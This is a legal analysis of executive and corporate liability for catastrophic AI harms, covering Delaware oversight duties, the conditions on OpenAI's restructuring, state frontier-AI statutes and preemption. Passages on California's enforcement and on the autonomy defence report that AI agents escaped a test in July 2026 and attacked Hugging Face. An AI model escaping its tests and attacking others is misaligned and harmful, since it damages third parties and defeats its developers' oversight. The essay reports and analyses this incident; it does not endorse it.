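A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, new flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and pushed the nose down. The disasters cost Boeing billions of dollars, and its shareholders sued the directors for the loss. One of the lead plaintiffs was New York State's comptroller, who could sue only because the state pension fund he runs owned Boeing shares.

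In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the oversight claims against the directors. She took the shareholders' allegations as true and found that they fit both kinds of breach. Before the crashes, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but focused on finance, managers reported on safety only when they chose to, and employees had no channel for raising safety concerns with the board. The Lion Air crash was then a red flag, but the board waited more than three weeks to hold its first call about it, made attendance optional, and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem.

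Two months after the ruling, the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. They admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to give some employees an ombudsman for their safety concerns.

All the money went to Boeing. Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims were the dead and their families, but wrote that corporate law recognises "another set of victims", the company and its shareholders. The families had to rely on their own lawsuits and a $500 million fund that Boeing had set up under an agreement with federal prosecutors. *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) also describes the directors' possible liability as being "to the stockholders". If the crashes had cost Boeing nothing, the directors would have owed no damages under this duty, however many people had died.

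### How much monitoring is enough

A board can escape liability with a fairly poor oversight system. Hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used that access to reach thousands of its customers. The board had made two committees responsible for cybersecurity. Frantz Ward reports that the committees met and discussed the risk but never reported back to the full board before the attack. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a Delaware judge found that this did not amount to bad faith and dismissed the case.

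The claim in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025) survived because a drug company's board had hardly any oversight system. It had no committee on compliance with the Food and Drug Administration's rules and no process for getting the agency's warning letters to directors, even as violations accumulated over five years. A frontier developer with a safety framework and a board committee looks much more like SolarWinds than like the drug company, even if the committee is not very good.

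The duty is also weaker where no law forbids what the company did. Delaware judges are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging ordinary business risks, and both Blue Bell and Boeing were in heavily regulated industries. A directors' lawyer would describe an inconclusive test on a new model as a business risk. A state law on testing would undermine that argument and might also create a separate ground for liability. In a 2011 case about the directors of Massey Energy, the mine owner, another Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Managers who knowingly have their company break a safety law therefore act in bad faith, even if they expect it to be profitable.

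### McDonald's and the duties of officers

Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* records. Whether officers had an oversight duty was unclear until January 2023, when Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled on a claim against David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources. Shareholders alleged that Fairhurst had ignored widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Laster held that officers owe the same oversight duty as directors, partly because directors depend on officers for information.

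The scope of the duty depends on the officer's job. A chief executive has to oversee the whole company. A head of human resources is mainly responsible for his own department, though he might have to report an especially glaring red flag elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a head of safety at an AI developer has to gather warnings about models and report them to superiors. Shareholders who sue must still prove that the officer acted in bad faith.

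Shareholders must also show that too many of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because they face a serious risk of liability themselves. Otherwise the directors decide whether to sue, because the claim belongs to the company. Boeing's shareholders met this requirement, but the McDonald's shareholders did not. Laster found that the McDonald's directors had responded to the harassment problem, and in March 2023 he dismissed the whole case, including the claim against Fairhurst. An officer who has misbehaved may therefore be safest from her own company's shareholders when the board is conscientious but prefers not to sue.

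### What a company charter can waive

Delaware lets a company's charter, its founding document, waive some claims for damages against its managers. It has allowed this for directors since 1986 and for the most senior officers since 2022.

| Claim for damages | Can the charter waive it for directors? | Can the charter waive it for officers? |
|---|---|---|
| A careless decision that harmed the company | Yes | No |
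| A careless decision that harmed shareholders directly, such as a badly handled merger | Yes | Yes |
| Bad faith, including a breach of the oversight duty | No | No |
| Disloyalty or an improper personal benefit | No | No |
| Injury to someone outside the company | No | No |

The first row matters most. If a board approves a reckless release after a hasty discussion, a charter waiver will usually protect the directors unless they acted in bad faith. The waiver does not protect a chief executive who made the same decision as an officer from a claim on the company's behalf. Delaware requires gross negligence for a breach of the duty of care, which is much easier to prove than bad faith. A chief executive who also sits on the board would naturally argue that she made the decision as a director.

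### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

A charity serves the public at large, so individual beneficiaries usually cannot sue when its directors neglect its purpose. The attorney general sues instead. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

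OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California reviewed the plan for more than a year. In October 2025 they conditionally agreed not to object to a revised version, in which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new company called OpenAI Group. The conditions appear in Jennings's announcement and in a memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with the nonprofit.

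OpenAI's for-profit company must have the same mission as its nonprofit, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps this control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up.

**Directors' duties.** On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

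The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require precautions or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and see the information the board receives.

These terms are unusually strong for directors but barely cover officers. The mission-only rule applies to the company's board and the committee, so it does not bind a chief executive when she sets a release date as an officer. Kolter is entitled to the safety information that the company's board receives, but if the chief executive keeps a safety memo to herself, neither board sees it, and the memorandum doesn't require her to share it.

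The two boards also share most of their members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical audit of the first year, finds that only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board, Kolter and Paul Christiano, whom OpenAI added in September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, is more positive about the terms but identifies a financial conflict. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which gives the people who can halt a release a reason to favour speed.

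### Enforcing the terms

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without his consent. But the memorandum sets no penalties, so if OpenAI breached it, he would probably ask the judge to order the company to do what it had promised. The memorandum also applies only to the two parties, which makes it very hard for a victim to sue on it.

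Both attorneys general have broader powers over the nonprofit itself. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the nonprofit's directors retained company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Courts can generally order a charity's directors to carry out their duties, remove them for serious breaches, and make them repay what a breach cost the charity. Proving a commercial motive would be difficult, because a committee that misjudged the evidence could sincerely say it had put the mission first.

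The memorandum also promises California regular meetings with senior executives and timely information about OpenAI's operations. Those promises have not satisfied Bonta. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation and issued a subpoena. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office complains that OpenAI responded with little more than public material, redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts". OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report.

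On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group for public nuisance and unfair competition. A state could bring those claims against any developer, whether or not a charity controlled it. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware has also served a subpoena. So far the restructuring has given the two states a closer view of OpenAI and a second set of legal arguments, but no judge has ruled on what its terms require.

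### What public benefit corporation status adds

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose charters commit them to a stated public benefit as well as to profit. Delaware's statute requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit.

Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them, even if they are killed with the help of its model. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, a judge will accept the directors' decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. This rule, too,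 covers directors but not officers.

For OpenAI, public benefit corporation status adds little to what the attorneys general obtained, since its charter replaces the usual balancing of interests with a stricter rule on safety. Anthropic's directors still have to balance its aim of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to choose most of those directors, but only the company and shareholders with large, long-held stakes can enforce the trust's terms. No charity controls Anthropic, so attorneys general lack the power over it that they have over OpenAI. Not For Private Gain pointed out that under OpenAI's original plan, only shareholders could have acted if the company had grossly disregarded its mission, and Anthropic is in roughly that position.

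Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any company that abuses its powers. Revocation would close the company without holding any officer accountable for a decision, and a court seems very unlikely to impose it on a major developer.

### Both routes in the release example

If the developer is an ordinary Delaware company, the uninformed chief executive is the most exposed to an oversight claim, because her company, like Boeing, had no channel for safety warnings. But shareholders would have to show that she knew she was neglecting her job. If she had hired a capable safety team and met regularly with a board committee, a judge might well decide that the company's oversight system was merely flawed, like SolarWinds's, and dismiss the claim.

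The memo was a red flag, but the warned chief executive responded by allowing one week of tests, and Delaware judges seldom treat a poor response as bad faith. Shareholders would do better to claim gross negligence, because she refused to wait five more weeks, which could have given her more information. The charter could not waive that claim. She would rely on the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that managers' decisions are informed and made in good faith. That presumption would do little to protect her if a statute had required the tests and she knew they were unfinished.

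The misled chief executive probably would not be liable. Delaware law expressly protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees and experts, and she would ask for similar protection as an officer. Petrin points out that such provisions do not cover AI tools. A director who relied on an AI system's summary of the tests rather than a colleague's would therefore have to show that trusting it was reasonable.

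If the developer has OpenAI's structure, an attorney general's options depend on whether the chief executive also sits on the nonprofit's board, as Sam Altman does. If she does, she owes a duty to the mission herself. Keeping the memo from the safety committee to protect a launch date would be good evidence that she breached that duty, and a court might remove her from the nonprofit's board. She would still run the company until its directors dismissed her. If she isn't on the nonprofit's board, the state would have to ask a court to make the nonprofit's directors use their powers.

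That is a weak punishment for 60 deaths, but a state could use charity law before anyone dies. An attorney general who learned of the memo in time could ask a court to order the safety committee to consider it before the release. In the case of the uninformed chief executive, a state could also seek an order requiring the nonprofit's directors to insist on a proper channel for warnings. The state would not have to prove that the killer would have failed without the model, or that anyone had acted recklessly.

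As in Boeing's case, the victims' families would gain little, because anything a negligent charity director repaid would go to the charity. The main exception is when a company cannot pay its debts. In *Giuliano*, the plaintiff was the drug company's bankruptcy trustee, who collects money for its creditors. Families who had won judgments against a bankrupt AI developer would be among its creditors, so they could share in whatever its trustee recovered from the officers.

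## State AI laws and the bills that would reach executives

A statute that imposes duties on a company strengthens several of the older rules against its officers. The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies only when there has been a violation, and Delaware judges are harder on managers who break the law than on managers who misjudge a risk. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on frontier models. None of these statutes makes officers personally liable or requires them to certify anything, and they mostly penalise failures to publish or report.

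### Three statutes from one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that December and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. The amended act copies much of California's wording, as does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

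All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | The same | The same |
| Main duties of a large developer | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments when releasing a model; report to the state on risks from internal use | The same, plus a filing that lists owners and contacts | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
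| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general; a financial services office handles filings and can fine developers that don't file | Attorney general; the emergency management agency has similar powers over filings |
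| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits a year later |
| Clause making officers liable | None | None | None |
| Certification by an officer | None | None | None; the outside auditor signs |

The harm threshold is narrower than the table suggests, because only three kinds of incident count. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. The release example qualifies because the killer used a pathogen and 60 people died. If a gunman killed 60 people using a chatbot's advice, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under these laws. The laws also exclude information available in substantially the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion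 resembles OpenAI's defence in the Florida shooting cases.

Amendments to California's bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### Where officers appear in the text

Two of the statutes, California's and Illinois's, require large developers to tell their officers about dangers that staff report. A developer must give the staff who handle serious risks an anonymous reporting channel. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer accused in a report.

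This is the most useful provision in either law for the uninformed chief executive in the release example. A safety researcher whose memo had stopped at a middle manager could have used the channel to go around him. But a quarterly digest can easily arrive after a launch that is six weeks away. Also, neither attorney general can collect the statutory penalty when a company fails to set up the channel, although California law lets a court award legal fees to a plaintiff who successfully sues over that failure.

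The reports may matter more as evidence. An officer who has received a specific warning can hardly tell a jury that she wasn't warned, so these two laws make future negligence and recklessness cases easier to prove.

Illinois also requires an audit. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including how it has designated and empowered the "senior personnel" responsible for them, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results. The only person required to sign anything is therefore an outsider. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, he warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability, the Daily Herald reported. The Act holds companies accountable but has no clause that does the same for the people who run them.

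New York could go further without another law. The new office in its Department of Financial Services decides what a developer's disclosure statement must contain and can add reporting requirements. The department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by their highest-ranking executive. It might try to require something similar from AI developers, though they would probably object that the power to collect information doesn't include the power to create personal duties.

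### Could a court hold an officer liable anyway?

Executives don't appear to be directly liable under the main penalty clauses, which apply to a "large frontier developer". A developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to. New York and Illinois define "person" to include an individual, but a chief executive doesn't train a model herself. To count her as a developer, a judge would have to read the definition much more broadly than the Californian court read "operator" in the case of the leaking petrol tank.

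A state could instead try the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and California is the best place for it because its courts already apply the doctrine to civil penalties. The violation would be the company's failure to follow its own safety framework, the only item on the penalty list that concerns how the company behaves rather than what it tells people. If a company promised in its framework to run six weeks of pathogen tests before any release and then broke that promise, a chief executive who had the power to keep it would share the liability.

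Each company writes its own framework, so a law that punishes companies for breaking their frameworks gives executives a reason to promise less. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk without the Safety Advisory Group's agreement, so a chief executive who rejected the group's advice could still comply. SB 53 also gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and a justification for it, so a company could apparently weaken its framework, release the model and publish the justification afterwards.

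Courts also reserve the doctrine for statutes that protect health or safety, but the California Legislature wrote that its intent was "to create more transparency". That text favours the defence, though a prosecutor could reasonably argue that transparency about mass-casualty weapons is a safety measure. Even if the prosecutor won, the penalty would be at most $1 million for each violation.

California's unfair competition law may be more practical. It lets the attorney general treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, and it applies to individuals who take part as well as to companies. An officer who personally ordered staff to ignore the framework, or who approved a safety report she knew to be false, would be exposed to liability. Nobody has yet tried this with SB 53. Because the law reaches only individuals who take part, it would do little about the uninformed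 chief executive. The good-faith exemption would protect the misled chief executive if she repeated the false test result in public and had reasonable grounds to believe it.

The statutes help a negligence claim in a more modest way. The California and New York legislatures both found that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. These findings don't create a duty of care, and neither state put one in the operative text. But all three laws preserve duties and remedies under other law, so a developer can't argue that publishing a framework fulfills its duties to the public. A published framework is also good evidence of what the company itself considered careful.

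### The duty that California vetoed

California nearly enacted a duty of care with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which passed both chambers of the legislature in August 2024. The bill would have required a developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

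Under SB 1047, a careless release could therefore have been a violation in itself, regardless of what the company had published or whether anyone died. The responsible corporate officer doctrine needs that kind of prohibition. In the release example, the state would have argued that a model is unreasonably dangerous if the safety team cannot rule out that it helps people make pathogens and five more weeks might settle the question. The company would have replied that uncertainty about whether the model helps is not itself a risk.

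The bill also came closer to naming officers. It required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance and to send the attorney general a statement of compliance. An earlier, harsher draft from the California Legislature would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires the signer to know that her statement is false. Without a duty to ask questions before signing, a careless chief executive who knew of no violations could have certified compliance in good faith.

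Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied stringent standards to even basic uses of a large system. He feared it would give the public "a false sense of security". He did not object to holding executives responsible, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley had opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

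Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but omits the duty of reasonable care. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version of the new law, which seems right.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the lighter approach, arguing that lawmakers should start with compulsory disclosure because detailed rules would soon fall behind AI. This is a good argument against writing a list of tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a duty of reasonable care, which changes with the technology because it depends on what a careful developer would do at the time. The drawback of such a duty is that an executive may not know whether she has met it until a jury decides, whereas she can check whether her company has published a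 report.

### The autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the measure as a simple guardrail that will remain effective as the technology changes.

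The section removes a defense but does not create a duty. The plaintiff still has to show that the defendant was careless under ordinary negligence law, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that the defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. In the release example, the section would change almost nothing, because the company would blame the killer rather than the model. It would matter much more after an incident like the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, where AI agents acted without instructions to attack. Its wording isn't limited to companies, so it should also apply if a state sues an officer who personally developed the model.

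New York's law, by contrast, preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a catastrophe. "Factor" is a broad word, and a developer could try to argue that it includes a model's unexpected behaviour.

### From recklessness to strict liability

Other proposals would set how much fault a claimant must prove. The most lenient is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February. Under the bill, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the European Union's rules or making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency.

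The case for a shield like this is that it gives developers certainty and a reason to publish. The drawback is that they would not be liable for ordinary negligence. A company with no way to get safety warnings to its chief executive could be grossly careless and still avoid liability, as long as it had put its documents online. If a court read "a developer", the term the shield uses, to mean only the company, families could sue the chief executive for negligence but not her far richer employer. A judge would try hard to avoid that result, and a legislature that wants such a shield should say whether it covers officers. Illinois has since enacted its audit law, which preserves other remedies. SB 3444 will lapse if it does not pass before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

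In Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, uses the middle standard of "knew, or had reason to know". If courts read those words as the mine safety commission does, the standard covers the chief executive who was warned but probably not the one who was uninformed. A state borrowing the phrase would also need to specify whose knowledge counts, since some courts treat a company as knowing something even when no individual in it does.

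Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a new offence for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. It would let prosecutors charge a company without first finding a guilty employee. As he has framed it, though, they would still have to show that an executive such as Sam Altman was personally guilty, unless the legislature added a clause about executives. The legislature's next regular session opens in March 2027.

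Because reasonable precautions are a defence, the crime Slabe proposes is close to negligence with the burden of proof reversed. He models it on a British offence from 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. His version would cover AI systems that a company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

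Reversing the burden of proof makes sense for a company, which has the test records and the engineers who can explain them. It makes less sense for an individual such as a former chief executive, who may have lost access to the files and could go to prison for failing to prove that she took care. An officer clause should therefore not copy Slabe's offence unchanged. That offence so far exists only in an article addressed mainly to Congress.

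The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability model bill is the strictest text and the only one whose definitions plainly seem to include executives. It defines a developer to include anyone who controls a developer "through day-to-day managerial authority" over how models are developed, trained, evaluated or released. It exempts an individual board member who lacks that authority, which would be unnecessary if the definition covered only companies. A chief executive who sets release dates therefore appears to be a developer herself, and so liable for the entire loss together with her company.

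The drafters may not have intended this, since most of the definition is ordinary language about parent companies and subsidiaries, but the result is questionable either way. The institute argues that reasonable care cannot remove the danger and that victims should not bear the cost. Both are reasons to make a company with billions of dollars pay, but an individual could never pay for a catastrophe. If she owes the same ruinous sum whether or not she ran the tests, the liability gives her little reason to run them. Her strongest incentive would be to leave the job or move her assets out of reach.

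The model bill has other gaps. Its threshold is 100 deaths or 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, so the 60 deaths in the release example would not qualify alone, though they could count towards a twelve-month total for all the developer's models. An attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation. The bill also voids any contract that requires someone who is not a frontier developer to indemnify one. Read literally, this would void liability insurance, presumably by accident. The company could still reimburse its chief executive, because the company is also a frontier developer.

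California's review process is unlikely to fill the gap. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers.

### What an officer clause would need

Most of these measures leave officers out or include them only by implication. A legislature that wants officers to take due care could begin with language like this: "An officer with authority to approve, delay or stop the release of a frontier model shall take due care to ensure that the developer completes the required tests first." The rest of the clause has to close the loopholes that officers in other industries have used.

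| Element | What the clause should provide | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A definite duty on the company | No release until staff finish prescribed tests and record what the tests could not rule out | The officer has no violation to prevent |
| The people covered | The chief executive, whoever approves the release, and anyone else with power to stop it, whatever their titles | The company moves the decision to someone who doesn't count as an officer |
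| The link to the violation | Power to prevent it is enough, and delegating the decision does not end the duty | An officer who stays away from the decision is safer than one who attends to it |
| The degree of fault | Failure to take due care, in those words | A court may require recklessness before it convicts |
| Minimum steps | A channel that brings her unresolved safety warnings before release, and a written answer to each | The state has to argue about what she should have suspected |
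| A signed statement | Which tests staff completed, which doubts remain and what she did to check | The state has to reconstruct her knowledge from emails |
| A reliance defence | She is not liable if she reasonably relied on results that someone outside the launch team had checked | A careful officer answers for a subordinate's lie |
| Personal penalties | Civil penalties for carelessness, prison only for criminal negligence or worse, and no reimbursement by the company | The company pays and the officer loses nothing |

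The first element is the hardest to write. A statute with a fixed list of tests will be out of date within months, and one that relies on the company's framework lets the company set its own standard. A workable compromise is to keep the officer's duty of due care in the statute and have a regulator prescribe tests for a few named dangers, such as pathogens, and update them often. The company could add its own tests but not drop the prescribed ones.

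Supporters of SB 1047's perjury clause were right to want a signature, but the officer should attest to what she did, not to the company's compliance. For example, she could state, "I read the safety team's unresolved warnings and answered each one." She can verify that claim before signing, and a prosecutor can test it afterwards. A carelessly false statement should be enough for a civil penalty, and a knowingly false one for a criminal charge.

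The clause should apply at release, so that the state can act without proving that the model caused a death. As in food safety law, though, the penalty would hardly reflect any deaths that followed, so a second offence could cover them. That offence would require proof that the officer was at least criminally negligent and that her breach contributed substantially to the deaths, and it could carry a correspondingly heavier sentence. The legislature should also say that a user's crime does not by itself break the chain of causation when the tests were meant to guard against that crime. Otherwise the defence will first argue that the killer's choice broke the chain, and in New York that argument might well succeed.

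## Constitutional and practical limits on state action

If a state sues or charges an officer, she will usually try to end the case before a court examines her decision. Her lawyers can argue that the court has no power over her, that federal law displaces the state's, or that the Constitution protects what she did. If they lose, her company may still be able to pay on her behalf.

### Executives who live elsewhere

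A court can hear almost any civil claim against someone who lives in its state. If the defendant lives elsewhere, due process requires the claim to be connected to something she herself did in the state or directed at it.

In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court let an actress in California sue an editor and a reporter there over a story they had produced in Florida, because they had aimed it at her in California. But it said courts must not judge employees' links with a state by their employer's activities. *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) is more helpful to executives. A police officer in Georgia had seized cash from two gamblers travelling to Nevada, and the Court held that they could not sue him in Nevada merely because they felt the loss there.

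The chief executive in the release example would rely on *Walden*, because she set one release date for the whole country and a user she had never heard of chose where to kill. The state could cite *Ford Motor v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), which held that a company serving a state's market can be sued there for related injuries. That should establish jurisdiction over the company, but it would not be enough to establish jurisdiction over her. The state would need evidence that she had approved something directed at the state, as Purdue's directors allegedly did with marketing in Massachusetts. Sam Altman has reserved the same objection to jurisdiction in Florida.

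*Garcia v. Character Technologies* could have tested these rules on AI executives. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with the company's chatbots. She named the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, personally. She conceded that the court had no jurisdiction over them under the usual tests, but argued that they were the company's alter egos, so its links with Florida counted as theirs (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). To succeed, she would have had to show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose that caused the injury.

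Judge Anne Conway did not decide whether this was true. In May 2025 she refused to dismiss the founders for the time being, gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence and let the founders raise the objection again afterwards. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that Garcia settled with the company, Google and both founders in January 2026. The case therefore does not establish that Florida can try an executive from another state. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders can be sued in Texas for harming children, parents argue* (2025) reported that the founders had also objected in a Texas case that they had no ties to that state, and that the parents there made the same alter-ego argument. That argument would be much weaker against the chief executive of a large developer with its own board, investors and thousands of staff.

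A state that lacks jurisdiction over an out-of-state officer can sue her where she lives. It could seek damages there, but courts traditionally refuse to enforce another state's penalties. It could also seek her consent to jurisdiction in advance. Delaware treats senior officers of its companies as having consented to its courts' jurisdiction in cases about their duties. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), a narrowly divided Supreme Court let Pennsylvania require companies to accept its courts' jurisdiction when they register to do business. Whether a state could require the same of a frontier developer's chief executive is untested. Even without consent, a safety statement that she signed and filed with the state would help establish jurisdiction, because it would be her own act directed at that state.

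In a criminal case, the harder problem is bringing an out-of-state executive to court. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a state can prosecute a homicide if the victim died there, wherever the defendant acted. But the Supreme Court's test in *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911) covers people outside the state whose acts were "intended to produce" harm within it, so an executive who was only reckless would argue that it does not cover her.

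The Constitution requires a governor to hand over a person who fled from the state seeking them, but this requirement does not cover an executive who was never in that state. California's extradition law allows but does not require its governor to surrender such a person for an act "intentionally resulting in a crime" in the state seeking them. In February 2025, New York's governor refused to send Louisiana a doctor accused of prescribing abortion pills to a patient there. A governor whose state depends on AI companies might well refuse to surrender an executive, who could then avoid arrest by staying away from the prosecuting state.

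### What Washington can override

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an executive order on state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order like this binds federal agencies, not states. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised can override a state law, so the order gives an officer no defence.

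The lawsuits have achieved little in court. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities while exempting efforts to promote diversity. A duty to test for pathogens doesn't classify anyone by race or sex, so that argument would not apply to it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's statement did not mention the task force, so it is unclear whether this is one of the task force's suits.

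Colorado replaced the law in May before any judge ruled. The more important lesson may be that fear of litigation can lead a state to weaken its own law. The Justice Department has since merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement asserting that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Courts would not have to accept that view. They would also find it hard to identify a conflict between federal law and a duty on safety testing, because Congress has passed no comparable statute on frontier models.

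Congress could change this. The leading bill is H.R. 9925, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this clause at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The clause would not apply to "generally applicable" laws that don't target AI developers.

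| State rule | Probable effect of the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| Negligence, homicide and catastrophe crimes | Spared, because they apply to everyone |
| General consumer protection law | Spared |
| An officer's duty to see that staff finish tests before release | Outside the three areas, but not expressly spared |
| An officer's signed statement to the state about test results | Barred as a transparency duty |
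| A duty to send a regulator any estimate of mass casualties | Barred as transparency or incident reporting |
| A compulsory outside audit | Barred |

The bill doesn't name tort law. It mentions criminal law only in a provision on people who use or deploy AI, and that provision does not protect duties on developers over training, testing or release. An ordinary manslaughter charge would survive under the broader exemption, but a new crime written for AI executives might not. A state could argue that a duty on an officer is not a duty on a developer, because the bill defines a developer as an "entity". Courts would probably reject that argument if the officer had to make a disclosure that the bill says her company need not make.

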